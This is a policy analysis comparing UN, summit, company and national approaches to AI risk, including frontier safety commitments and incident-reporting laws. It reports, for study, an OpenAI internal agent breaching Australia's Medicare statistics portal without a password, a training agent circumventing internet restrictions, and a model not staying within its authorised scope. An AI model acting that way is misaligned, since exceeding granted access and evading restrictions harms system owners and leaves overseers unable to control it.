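In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created two bodies on AI that all member states can follow. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms and speak for themselves rather than their governments. No more than two may come from one country. Each year, the panel summarizes existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects to inform policy, without recommending any particular policy. It released a preliminary report in July 2026. It cannot set limits on models or order developers to hand over data, and military AI is outside its scope.

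The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and other groups discuss what to do about AI, partly on the basis of the panel's findings. It first took place in Geneva in July 2026 and will take place again in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, but the participants do not negotiate rules. Magliveras concludes that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation of AI, and notes that nobody there is discussing a treaty.

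When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. American diplomats said the panel went beyond the UN's competence. The Assembly still appointed two American and two Chinese experts.

The vote shows both how much support the panel has and its main practical problem. A few companies, mainly American, hold most of the evidence it needs about loss of control. The panel can read what OpenAI and METR publish about the Hugging Face attack, but it has no right to see the agents' logs. It is better placed to collect evidence on the effects of AI, because those appear everywhere. For example, a health ministry in Zambia may notice that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Bemba long before its developers do.

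### Summits and joint tests

The United States, Britain and their partners mostly chose smaller forums. Britain invited a limited group of countries, including China, to Bletchley in 2023, and three more summits followed. More countries joined over time, but which ones signed depended on the subject.

| Text | United States | China | United Kingdom | India | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
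| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Misuse and loss of control in frontier AI |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Common thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Wider access to AI and its benefits |

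The Seoul statement contained the most demanding commitments on frontier risks. Its signatories agreed to work towards common thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They mentioned models that could help with chemical or biological weapons or evade human oversight. China, one of the two countries that most needed to accept the thresholds, took part in the meeting but did not sign. In Paris, Britain declined to sign partly because it found the text too vague about global governance and lacking on national security.

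At the New Delhi summit, the United States and China both signed a document that put development first. Its commitments were voluntary and mostly about access. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The two rivals' signatures count in India's favour as a host, but because the document required little of them, they do not show that either country would sign a rule on frontier models.

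A smaller group has done more practical work. In November 2024, government bodies that test AI formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten founding members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that, like CAISI's, leaves out "safety".

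Its members first tested one of Meta's open-weight models, checking among other things whether different laboratories got comparable results from the same test. In the second exercise, they tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English. In the third, in 2025, they tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks.

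These tests are useful, but the network cannot make a developer submit a model or delay its release, and the exercises aimed mainly to improve testing methods. China has not joined the network. Its nearest equivalent to a member institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, talks to foreign researchers, but the network's testers have no regular way to compare results with the people who know Chinese frontier models best. Of the ten founding members, only Kenya is also on SESEC's list of WAICO signatories.

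### The charge of Chinese influence

WAICO's critics think Beijing created it to spread Chinese rules. The strongest account of how this could work comes from Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Slovak research institute. WAICO could train officials, set standards and build networks, and its members might then argue for China's approach in more influential forums. It would not have to replace the UN or pass binding rules to do this. Caster fears that China's approach would give states control over information and leave little room for human rights law.

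Supporters of WAICO reply that any state may join and that the organisation accepts the UN's central role. Beijing presents the original proposal, covered in Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025), as a supplement to the UN. Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had launched in 2023. Supporters also argue that someone has to give countries outside the clubs of rich states a part in writing the rules. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body with six members among the founders, says that rules should reflect the interests of countries still building their digital capacity.

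Kazakhstan's behaviour supports the case for open institutions to some extent. Three weeks before it signed in Shanghai, its AI minister went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that the country needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. A government that joins both can use each offer to improve the other, which a Chinese client would be unlikely to do.

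Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, takes a milder view of WAICO than Caster does. She thinks it mostly gathers projects that China was already running with individual countries, and that Chinese norms may spread more through cheap models and infrastructure than through documents. If so, a country could adopt Chinese standards without any vote in Shanghai. She also thinks WAICO could encourage better safety testing of Chinese models.

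China does have influence over WAICO, as its critics say, since it proposed and hosts the organisation and will probably provide much of its funding. But that influence alone does not make WAICO's work bad, and Western governments also shaped the initiatives that 118 countries had no part in. WAICO's independence would be easier to judge from what it does when other members' interests differ from China's. Its claim to independence would be much more credible if, for example, it published a test showing that a popular Chinese model helped users make weapons.

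### Breadth and depth

An organisation that includes nearly every country is most useful against misuse. A criminal can download a model in one country, rent computers in a second and attack a hospital in a third. Police and network defenders in all three need to recognise the attack and know whom to call, and many lack the training that WAICO promises.

Wide membership helps much less with preventing loss of control during training or testing. A few developers and the two governments with the most authority over them make the relevant decisions. If 150 countries agreed on a safety test and the United States refused it, American companies could carry on as before. The other countries could refuse to buy untested models, but they would then lose the access that many of them joined to get.

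*Moving Beyond Competition* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) recommends cooperation in one field at a time instead of a search for universal principles. It is based on 714 policy documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO. Applied to AI risks, this approach would let a large group of states share reports of AI-assisted fraud while a smaller group worked on tests for biological weapons. The smaller group would need to include China, which was not among the Seoul signatories or in the network of testers.

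Some Chinese experts want the wider bodies to do more than training. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, argued in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) for a system centred on the UN. It also complained that export controls make countries less willing to cooperate. Its next report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), is more practical. The report counts loss of control among the catastrophic risks but ranks misuse and failures of critical systems as more pressing now. It proposes comparable safety tests, checks on whether developers keep their commitments, joint incident reporting and help for countries that lack testers. It also assesses the readiness of 24 countries.

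That list is close to what Western safety researchers ask for, and a Cambridge researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped lead the project. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent all had people among the contributors, but no American frontier developer did. The report does not represent any government's position. But if the Chinese companies that contributed let testers from Kenya or Brazil examine their next models before release, China could show, without needing American permission, that an open institution can do more than hand out technology.

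## The case for starting with agreement among developers

Alibaba and OpenAI could each open a model to foreign testers without waiting for a treaty. Some researchers consider this the best reason to start with developers. A few companies own the most capable models, keep the records of what those models do and employ many of the people who understand them. These companies can change a test within weeks, whereas the American and Chinese governments took more than two years to get from their first talks in Geneva to an incident channel.

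Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, pointed out that leading developers in both countries had already promised similar precautions, while their governments had agreed on little beyond human control of nuclear weapons. He suggested that companies put up "temporary scaffolding" until governments build something permanent. He expected voluntary promises to set a minimum for later regulation, not to replace it.

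### What the companies promised

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, where governments signed a separate ministerial statement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI joined. Zhipu was the only Chinese company on the original list, although the organisers had approached others. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

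In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed their own commitments. China's AI Industry Alliance, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides, organised the commitments. A revised version followed in July 2025. The table compares the original Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), with the Chinese texts in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) and Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025).

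| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 | China, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | For severe risks, before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Red-teaming before release or update | Unchanged |
| Thresholds | The level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" risk baselines | Unchanged |
| If a model crosses one | Continue only if safeguards keep the remaining risk below the threshold; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy | Procedures for handling risk, but no promise to stop | Unchanged |
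| Misuse | Named | Not named | Named, for high-risk settings |
| Loss of control | Not named | "Uncontrollable elements", as a research subject | Not named |
| Open-weight release | No separate rule | "Appropriate" safety measures | Unchanged |

The largest difference is over when to stop. A company that signed in Seoul has to decide in advance how much risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose that level and monitor how close its models come to it. A Chinese signatory can exceed the baseline it sets and still keep its promise if it has a procedure for dealing with the result. Singer suggests that Beijing wanted AI to boost the economy and was wary of anything resembling its earlier crackdown on technology companies, so a firm stopping rule would have sent the wrong signal.

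Loss of control is nearly absent from both sets of promises. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the Seoul signatories had not mentioned AI control or scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. It also criticized the lack of any rule on how companies use AI internally. That criticism looks stronger since the Hugging Face attack. The Seoul promise to assess risks during training might cover a test like OpenAI's, but the words "as appropriate" leave the decision to the company.

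The Chinese companies originally had the opposite gap, since they promised to study uncontrollable elements in AI agents and robots but did not mention misuse. The July 2025 revision added misuse and a promise to share experience internationally, but it dropped the phrase about uncontrollable elements, which was the text's only explicit reference to loss of control. So the two sides moved closer together on misuse, which was already the easier of the two subjects.

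Chinese and American developers all promise red-teaming, but they may test for different things. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) notes that the sample questions for red-teaming in China's standards treat efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as "undermining national unity". A tester in Beijing could fail a chatbot for recommending a cultural exchange programme, an answer that a tester in San Francisco would consider harmless. A joint promise to red-team would therefore need to list the dangers to test for.

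### Misuse and loss of control in company policies

The Seoul signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks, which show more clearly what each company would do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. OpenAI lists some of the abilities closest to loss of control, such as undermining safeguards and replicating without permission, separately as areas for further research and doesn't set the same thresholds for them.

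On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level, and it began releasing the model two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Restricting access is a reasonable response to misuse, because it keeps a dangerous ability from most customers. It would work less well if the danger came from the model's own conduct, because the people testing the model inside the company would be exposed first.

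Anthropic tests for both misuse and loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers, praises Anthropic's evaluations of autonomous research and scheming, and its commitments to third-party audits. But the institute concludes that the large American developers' frameworks "have weak teeth", since they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

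The nearest Chinese equivalent comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also builds models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Their July 2025 framework sets two warning levels. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and the developer should suspend development, deployment or both if it crosses a "red line". The lab applied the framework to misuse, through hacking and weapons, and to loss of control, through deception and self-replication. According to GCSP, the framework requires tests for extreme-risk capabilities before release. An American engineer would find little to object to in this structure, and it includes the stopping rule that the Chinese industry commitments lack.

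But the framework does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, and the commercial developers' record is disputed. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that the Chinese companies in the Seoul group had not kept their promises there, and that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of the Chinese commitments. A reader replied on the AI Frontiers newsletter that the second round was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and others had disclosed in July 2025 how they carried out the first round. Both accounts could be right, because the Chinese commitments never required the kind of framework that the Seoul commitments did.

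Outside bodies also run some tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state think tank that leads the Chinese commitments, tested 15 DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models in July 2025 and rated two of them high risk (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, 2026). In February 2026 it extended its benchmark to frontier risks (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #26*). The China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched the July 2025 revision, does not test models itself, but some of its members do, including CAICT and the Shanghai lab (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, 2025). A foreign developer looking for a Chinese partner would do better to approach one of those members than the association itself.

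Chinese companies have also begun to act individually. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on cyber offence in the Kimi models. In May, however, Concordia had found through its monitoring of frontier models that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. This fits the priorities of at least one state-affiliated think tank, which ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

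A November 2026 report from the World Internet Conference leaves more room for agreement. It recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and keep the means to roll back a model or shut it down, for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, including loss of control. If the Chinese companies that contributed to the report added this recommendation to their own commitments, those commitments would be much closer to the ones made in Seoul.

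### Calls to slow down in 2026

Employees of frontier developers had already asked for more than better tests in "Pacing the Frontier", their July letter on automated AI research. They addressed it to the US government, which suggests they did not expect their employers to manage a slowdown alone.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed three steps in a 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier": outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had on its own delayed a model over safety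 concerns.

An embedded evaluator would see much more than testers who receive a finished model. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express article *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, explains that the evaluator would have the same access as an employee and could watch training as it happened. If a model showed a specified dangerous ability, a checkpoint would apply. The evaluator might notice during a test that agents had begun messaging each other on an unauthorised message board. But the evaluator would also need authority to call a halt, or at least a right to report outside the company, and a pledge of access does not automatically include either.

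No Chinese rule entitles an independent evaluator to stay inside a laboratory. Regulators in China can inspect a developer's training data and algorithms, and a new version of the national safety framework, 3.0, calls for developers to check safety during training. Zhao notes that the framework covers models that deceive evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves. The framework is guidance, however, and does not give independent evaluators a right to stay.

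Neither the Chinese nor the US government welcomed a slowdown. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Chinese state media called the idea a "Cold War playbook", while Trump condemned efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. A Chinese developer that endorsed Amodei's second step would have contradicted its foreign ministry.

On 29 September, Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories promised more about supervision than about halting work. An auditor can tell the board that the company has broken its own rule, but that helps only if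 the rule is good.

No Chinese company signed the accord. The closest Chinese counterpart from 2026 is a set of safety commitments for AI agents, which 13 companies signed in early February, according to Concordia AI. Agents are a good subject for such commitments, since they caused the summer's incidents at American companies. But the two sets of promises are separate and national, and neither group has any say in how the other keeps its promises.

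### Whether a company will pause alone

Developers find voluntary agreement hardest when keeping a promise means falling behind competitors. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version does require Anthropic to publish risk reports and safety plans, but the Future of Life Institute still wants the company to reverse part of the change.

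Anthropic's reasoning makes sense for one company, since a pause by the most careful developer may let a less careful one take the lead. But if four developers adopt the same rule, with none far ahead, and all discover that their safeguards are inadequate, each can cite the other three as a reason to continue. All four might prefer a joint pause, but none would start one under this rule. OpenAI's framework has had a similar exception since April 2025, when the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

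This is a good argument for Amodei's second step, since coordination could remove the fear of being overtaken. It also shows the limits of a purely American agreement, because a company that refuses to pause for fear of a competitor in San Francisco can use the same excuse about one in Hangzhou.

OpenAI's decision to stop some work in September complicates this picture. After an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, the company said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Both decisions were expensive, and no rival had promised to do the same.

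They show that a developer may pause when its own system has misbehaved and it would have to answer for the next incident. OpenAI also kept control over when to resume. The incentive to pause is weaker before anything has gone wrong, which is when a threshold is supposed to work. It is also weaker for misuse, because a company may never learn that a terrorist used its model, and the victims are usually strangers.

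Chinese developers have different incentives. They generally treat safety as a regulatory requirement rather than a research priority, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), and regulators still concentrate on content. Several people told Asia Society that American chip restrictions make this worse by leaving developers less computing power for tests. These people have an interest in saying so, and a company with more chips might use them all for training. But their complaint points to something an American government could trade, such as computing time reserved for safety evaluations.

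Government influence can also make a Chinese company's promise more durable. Singer notes that the AI Industry Alliance drew up an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020 that later became a basis for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the ministry behind the alliance came to want a stopping rule, a clause that Chinese companies had adopted voluntarily could become law within a few years.

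### What the law and national security allow

Competition law could be an obstacle for American developers that want to slow down together. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals can often work on a common testing standard or warn each other about a security flaw, but a pact to delay products looks much more like a cartel. A safety motive might not protect it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public. European Union law lists agreements that limit "technical development" among its examples of what is forbidden.

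Amodei's first step avoids most of this difficulty because each developer can invite an embedded evaluator without any agreement with its rivals. The second step probably needs government approval, such as a legal exemption, from an administration that has rejected a slowdown.

Trade secrets limit what companies will share with each other, even when the law allows sharing. The Seoul signatories may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially valuable detail. This exception is sensible because a detailed account of how a model failed a weapons test could help a terrorist as well as a competitor, but it also lets a company withhold an embarrassing result by calling it confidential.

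National security restrictions further limit cooperation between American and Chinese companies. In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed in Seoul, the US government put it on the Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send it goods and technology covered by American export law. Asia Society found that removal from such lists was the goodwill gesture Chinese contacts most often requested from Washington. The controls generally exempt published tests, but an American engineer might need legal advice before privately helping Zhipu fix a weakness in its model.

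The political risk is at least as great. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes advanced Chinese AI as "a serious and growing threat" to American security and counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. An American company seen helping one of them would have to explain itself to Congress. Chinese companies may face similar questions at home, since Beijing introduced its own export controls on AI in the autumn of 2026. However, Concordia AI does not expect those controls to end open-weight releases.

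These limits rule out a private treaty between OpenAI and DeepSeek, but companies could still publish comparable promises separately. Each could name the same few dangerous abilities, state the test result at which it would stop and report how its latest model performed, without revealing its training methods. When Zhipu signed in Seoul, it promised to publish thresholds and a procedure to follow if a model crosses them, so it could go first in China without negotiating anything new.

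## Whether national rules treat the same danger alike

Even if Zhipu published its thresholds, it would still have to obey the law in each country where it offers a model. The Strategic Foresight Group claims that governments are converging on the same few dangers. For an agreement, it is more useful to compare the duties that the same model, or the same accident, would bring in Brussels, Sacramento, Seoul and Beijing, and at present those duties often differ.

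### What American and Chinese documents share

The most systematic comparison of the United States and China predates most of these laws. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents, collected in April 2024. The researchers read each document in its original language and labelled every passage about a risk or a way of governing it, 430 in all. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled their differences by discussion. They called an overlap strong if most of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if the two sides mostly meant or stressed different things.

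The comparison found strong overlap between national rules on four subjects: telling users how a system works, making systems reliable, using AI to improve safety, and consulting people outside government. A negotiator could agree to all four without addressing weapons or runaway agents. Overlap was only moderate on dangerous capabilities, the category that includes both, and on model evaluations, adversarial testing and licensing. It was weak on risk assessments, disclosure, liability and controls on inputs such as computing power, several of which a binding agreement would probably need.

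The moderate overlap between the Chinese and American passages on chemical weapons can mislead, because the two sides test for different things. CAICT, the Chinese state think tank, tested whether models would help with hazardous chemicals, but it listed the subject under content security, near gambling and pornography. The test in American documents was how much more a model would help a weapon-maker than the internet already does. A model that refuses every question naming a banned substance could therefore pass the Chinese test and still fail the American one by helping a chemist who never names the substance.

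On models that replicate themselves or evade oversight, Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern but far more American discussion.

The American side of the comparison is out of date. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from executive-branch documents, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues also left out state laws, which now contain the main American duties on frontier developers. In China, TC260 included chemical and biological weapons in a draft safety standard in 2024 and then removed them, but Framework 2.0 covered them again a year later. The two governments may therefore be closer on weapons than the paper found, and further apart on bias, which the Trump administration no longer wants in its risk framework.

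### Which models the laws cover

Biden's order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The federal duty ended with the order, but California adopted the same threshold in SB 53, a law on frontier developers that its governor signed in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Its legislators originally also required training to cost more than $100 million, but the final version uses California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Both states count computation spent on later modifications toward the threshold and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

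South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, though its decree combines that figure with tests of how advanced a system is and how much it affects people. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, presuming that a model carries systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would normally face the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but none of the duties in SB 53.

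China's binding rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, regardless of the amount of computation involved. They also require a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. GCSP reports that TC260's framework has a special tier near 10²⁶ FLOP and counts this as evidence of convergence, but the framework is guidance and not binding.

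Thresholds can differ from place to place and still be useful, because developers could follow the lowest one. The greater problem is that computation does not reliably identify some of the models governments worry about. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below every threshold in these laws. The EU could still designate such a model on other grounds, but California would need a new law to cover it.

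### What developers must test and report

The EU has the clearest duty to test. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce the risks they find. A code of practice explains in detail how to do this. Developers that choose not to sign it must show the Commission that they meet the law in another way. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply with the law.

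California mostly requires developers to disclose what they do. A large developer must publish a safety framework, with its thresholds for catastrophic risk, and a transparency report for each new model. It must also send the state, every three months, an assessment of risks from its internal use of models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill requires developers to say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks but sets no particular standard for these disclosures. A company with a weak test could therefore comply by describing it accurately. New York takes nearly the same approach.

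South Korean law requires developers above the threshold to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry promised at the start not to impose fines for at least a year.

Chinese services face a more exact test, but for different risks. TC260's standard for generative AI is formally a recommendation, but it guides the official security assessment. Testers sample at least 1,000 answers, of which 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. The standard's 31 categories of risk include discrimination, breaches of privacy and challenges to the political system, but none covers a model that escapes its operators' control.

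The reporting deadlines differ even more. The table separates binding law from voluntary texts and from law that is not yet in force.

| | Status | Models or services covered | Before release | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act binding; code voluntary | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluation, adversarial testing and risk reduction | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
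| California | Binding since January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Published framework and report; no set test | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| New York | Enacted; in force from January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Much as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| South Korea | Binding since January 2026; fines delayed | From 10²⁶ FLOP, with other conditions | Risk assessment and reduction | No fixed number of hours or days |
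| China | Service and network rules binding; TC260 standards and framework mostly voluntary | Public services in China, whatever their size | Security assessment, mostly of content | One to four hours for serious network incidents |

These deadlines start from different events. China's apply to cybersecurity incidents of all kinds, and whoever runs the affected network must report them. Infrastructure operators have one hour and most others have four. In the EU and the two American states, the developer must report, and the deadline starts only when it discovers that its model was involved.

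How a law defines an incident also matters more than how many days it gives developers to report one. GCSP mentions that California requires reports on stolen weights and loss of control, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the loss of control must cause death or bodily injury. A developer that lost control of a model for a week and regained it before anyone was hurt would have no duty to report under that category. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

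Both states have one reporting category aimed more directly at the model's conduct. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a developer must report any model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is the closest either American law comes to requiring a warning before loss of control injures someone.

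### The Medicare portal

A real case shows what these rules would have done. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. The agent got the server to run its commands without a password, read internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

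OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, opened the email nearly 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September.

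Like the Hugging Face attack, this was a brief loss of control. Australian officials rated the impact as low, so the case is a hard test for laws that depend on the amount of harm.

California law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the breach. Nobody was hurt, the model's weights were not moved, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agent got around the blocks on an Australian website, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. If the breach had qualified, the company would have had until 27 August, 15 days after discovery, to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's shorter deadline would have fallen on about 15 August, but its law had not taken effect, and its definition would probably have excluded the breach too.

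The EU comes closest to requiring a report. The AI Act defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and the Medicare breach caused none of them. But the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also includes serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to file an initial report. If the AI Office had agreed that the Medicare breach was one of these, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August. Its lawyers could have objected that the breach was minor, that it happened outside the EU, and that the Act's duties apply to models placed on the EU market, while this was an internal version.

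If the model met South Korea's conditions, the country would have expected OpenAI to have a system for monitoring and handling accidents. South Korea sets no deadline for reporting a single breach to the ministry, and a breach in Australia might not have affected Korean users. The Chinese rule would not have applied to OpenAI or the Australian agency. If the portal had been in China, its operator would have had to report a sufficiently serious breach within hours of finding it.

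| Regime | Would anyone have had to report? | To whom | Latest date, if the breach had qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Possibly OpenAI, under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, authorities in EU countries | 17 August |
| California | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services | 27 August |
| New York, had its act been in force | Probably not | Department of Financial Services | About 15 August |
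| South Korea | No duty tied to this breach | Science ministry | None fixed |
| China, had the portal been there | The portal's operator, if the breach was serious enough | Chinese authorities | Within hours of discovery |

None of these regimes would have obliged OpenAI, or the government that received its report, to tell Australia. According to the text reproduced by CounselStack, California's officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and suitable state agencies, though they must first consider trade secrets and national security. The state also publishes an annual summary, but it will be anonymised and aggregated (Mayer Brown, 2025), so an Australian reader could not have recognised the Medicare portal in it. Australia did not require AI-related cyber incidents to be reported, but its government is now considering this.

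A reporting rule that applied only to victims would also have failed. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might not have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A four-hour reporting deadline like China's does not help if the operator never notices the intruder. The rule would have to require the developer to report, since it had the evidence.

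Kwon said the company had delayed its warning because it wanted more facts, and had since learned that it is better to warn with partial information than to wait. The EU's code and New York's law both let a developer report early and correct the details later. OpenAI also told the inquiry that it would welcome compulsory reporting, and it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about misbehaving agents. So the companies may not be the main obstacle to a common rule. Governments would need to agree that a harmless breach is worth reporting when the behaviour behind it could do harm elsewhere, and that the country where it happened should be told directly.

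### How prepared 24 countries are

Australia's experience is fairly typical, if the November 2026 report from the World Internet Conference is right. Its researchers assessed 24 countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Ethiopia, on 22 indicators in six areas, including institutions, technical testing and cross-border cooperation. They placed each country in one of five tiers for each indicator and counted the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

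Countries did best at the things governments usually do first. The World Internet Conference found that 16 of the 24 had stable arrangements for writing and updating AI standards, and 14 for taking part in international bodies. Only seven had them for warning other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises, six for reporting incidents and near misses, and five for controlling how AI systems are deployed.

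The result on cross-border warnings may be too favourable. It is based on whether a country belongs to an emergency network, has an information-sharing arrangement that covers AI, signs joint notices or takes part in exercises. None of these criteria covers whether anyone must tell a foreign government that its hospital or ministry has been attacked. A country could do well on all four, and the Australian government could still learn of an attack in Australia only through an email to a public inbox.

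In other respects the assessment may be too harsh. The researchers counted cybersecurity rules only if they mentioned AI, so a country gets no credit for a general rule requiring fast reporting of all hacking. If they found no public evidence of an arrangement, they recorded it as absent, which penalises governments that are secretive or have poor websites. They also counted EU law separately for France, Germany and Italy, so a single regulation can improve three countries' results. The researchers give no overall ranking, exclude military AI and warn against applying their findings to countries outside the sample.

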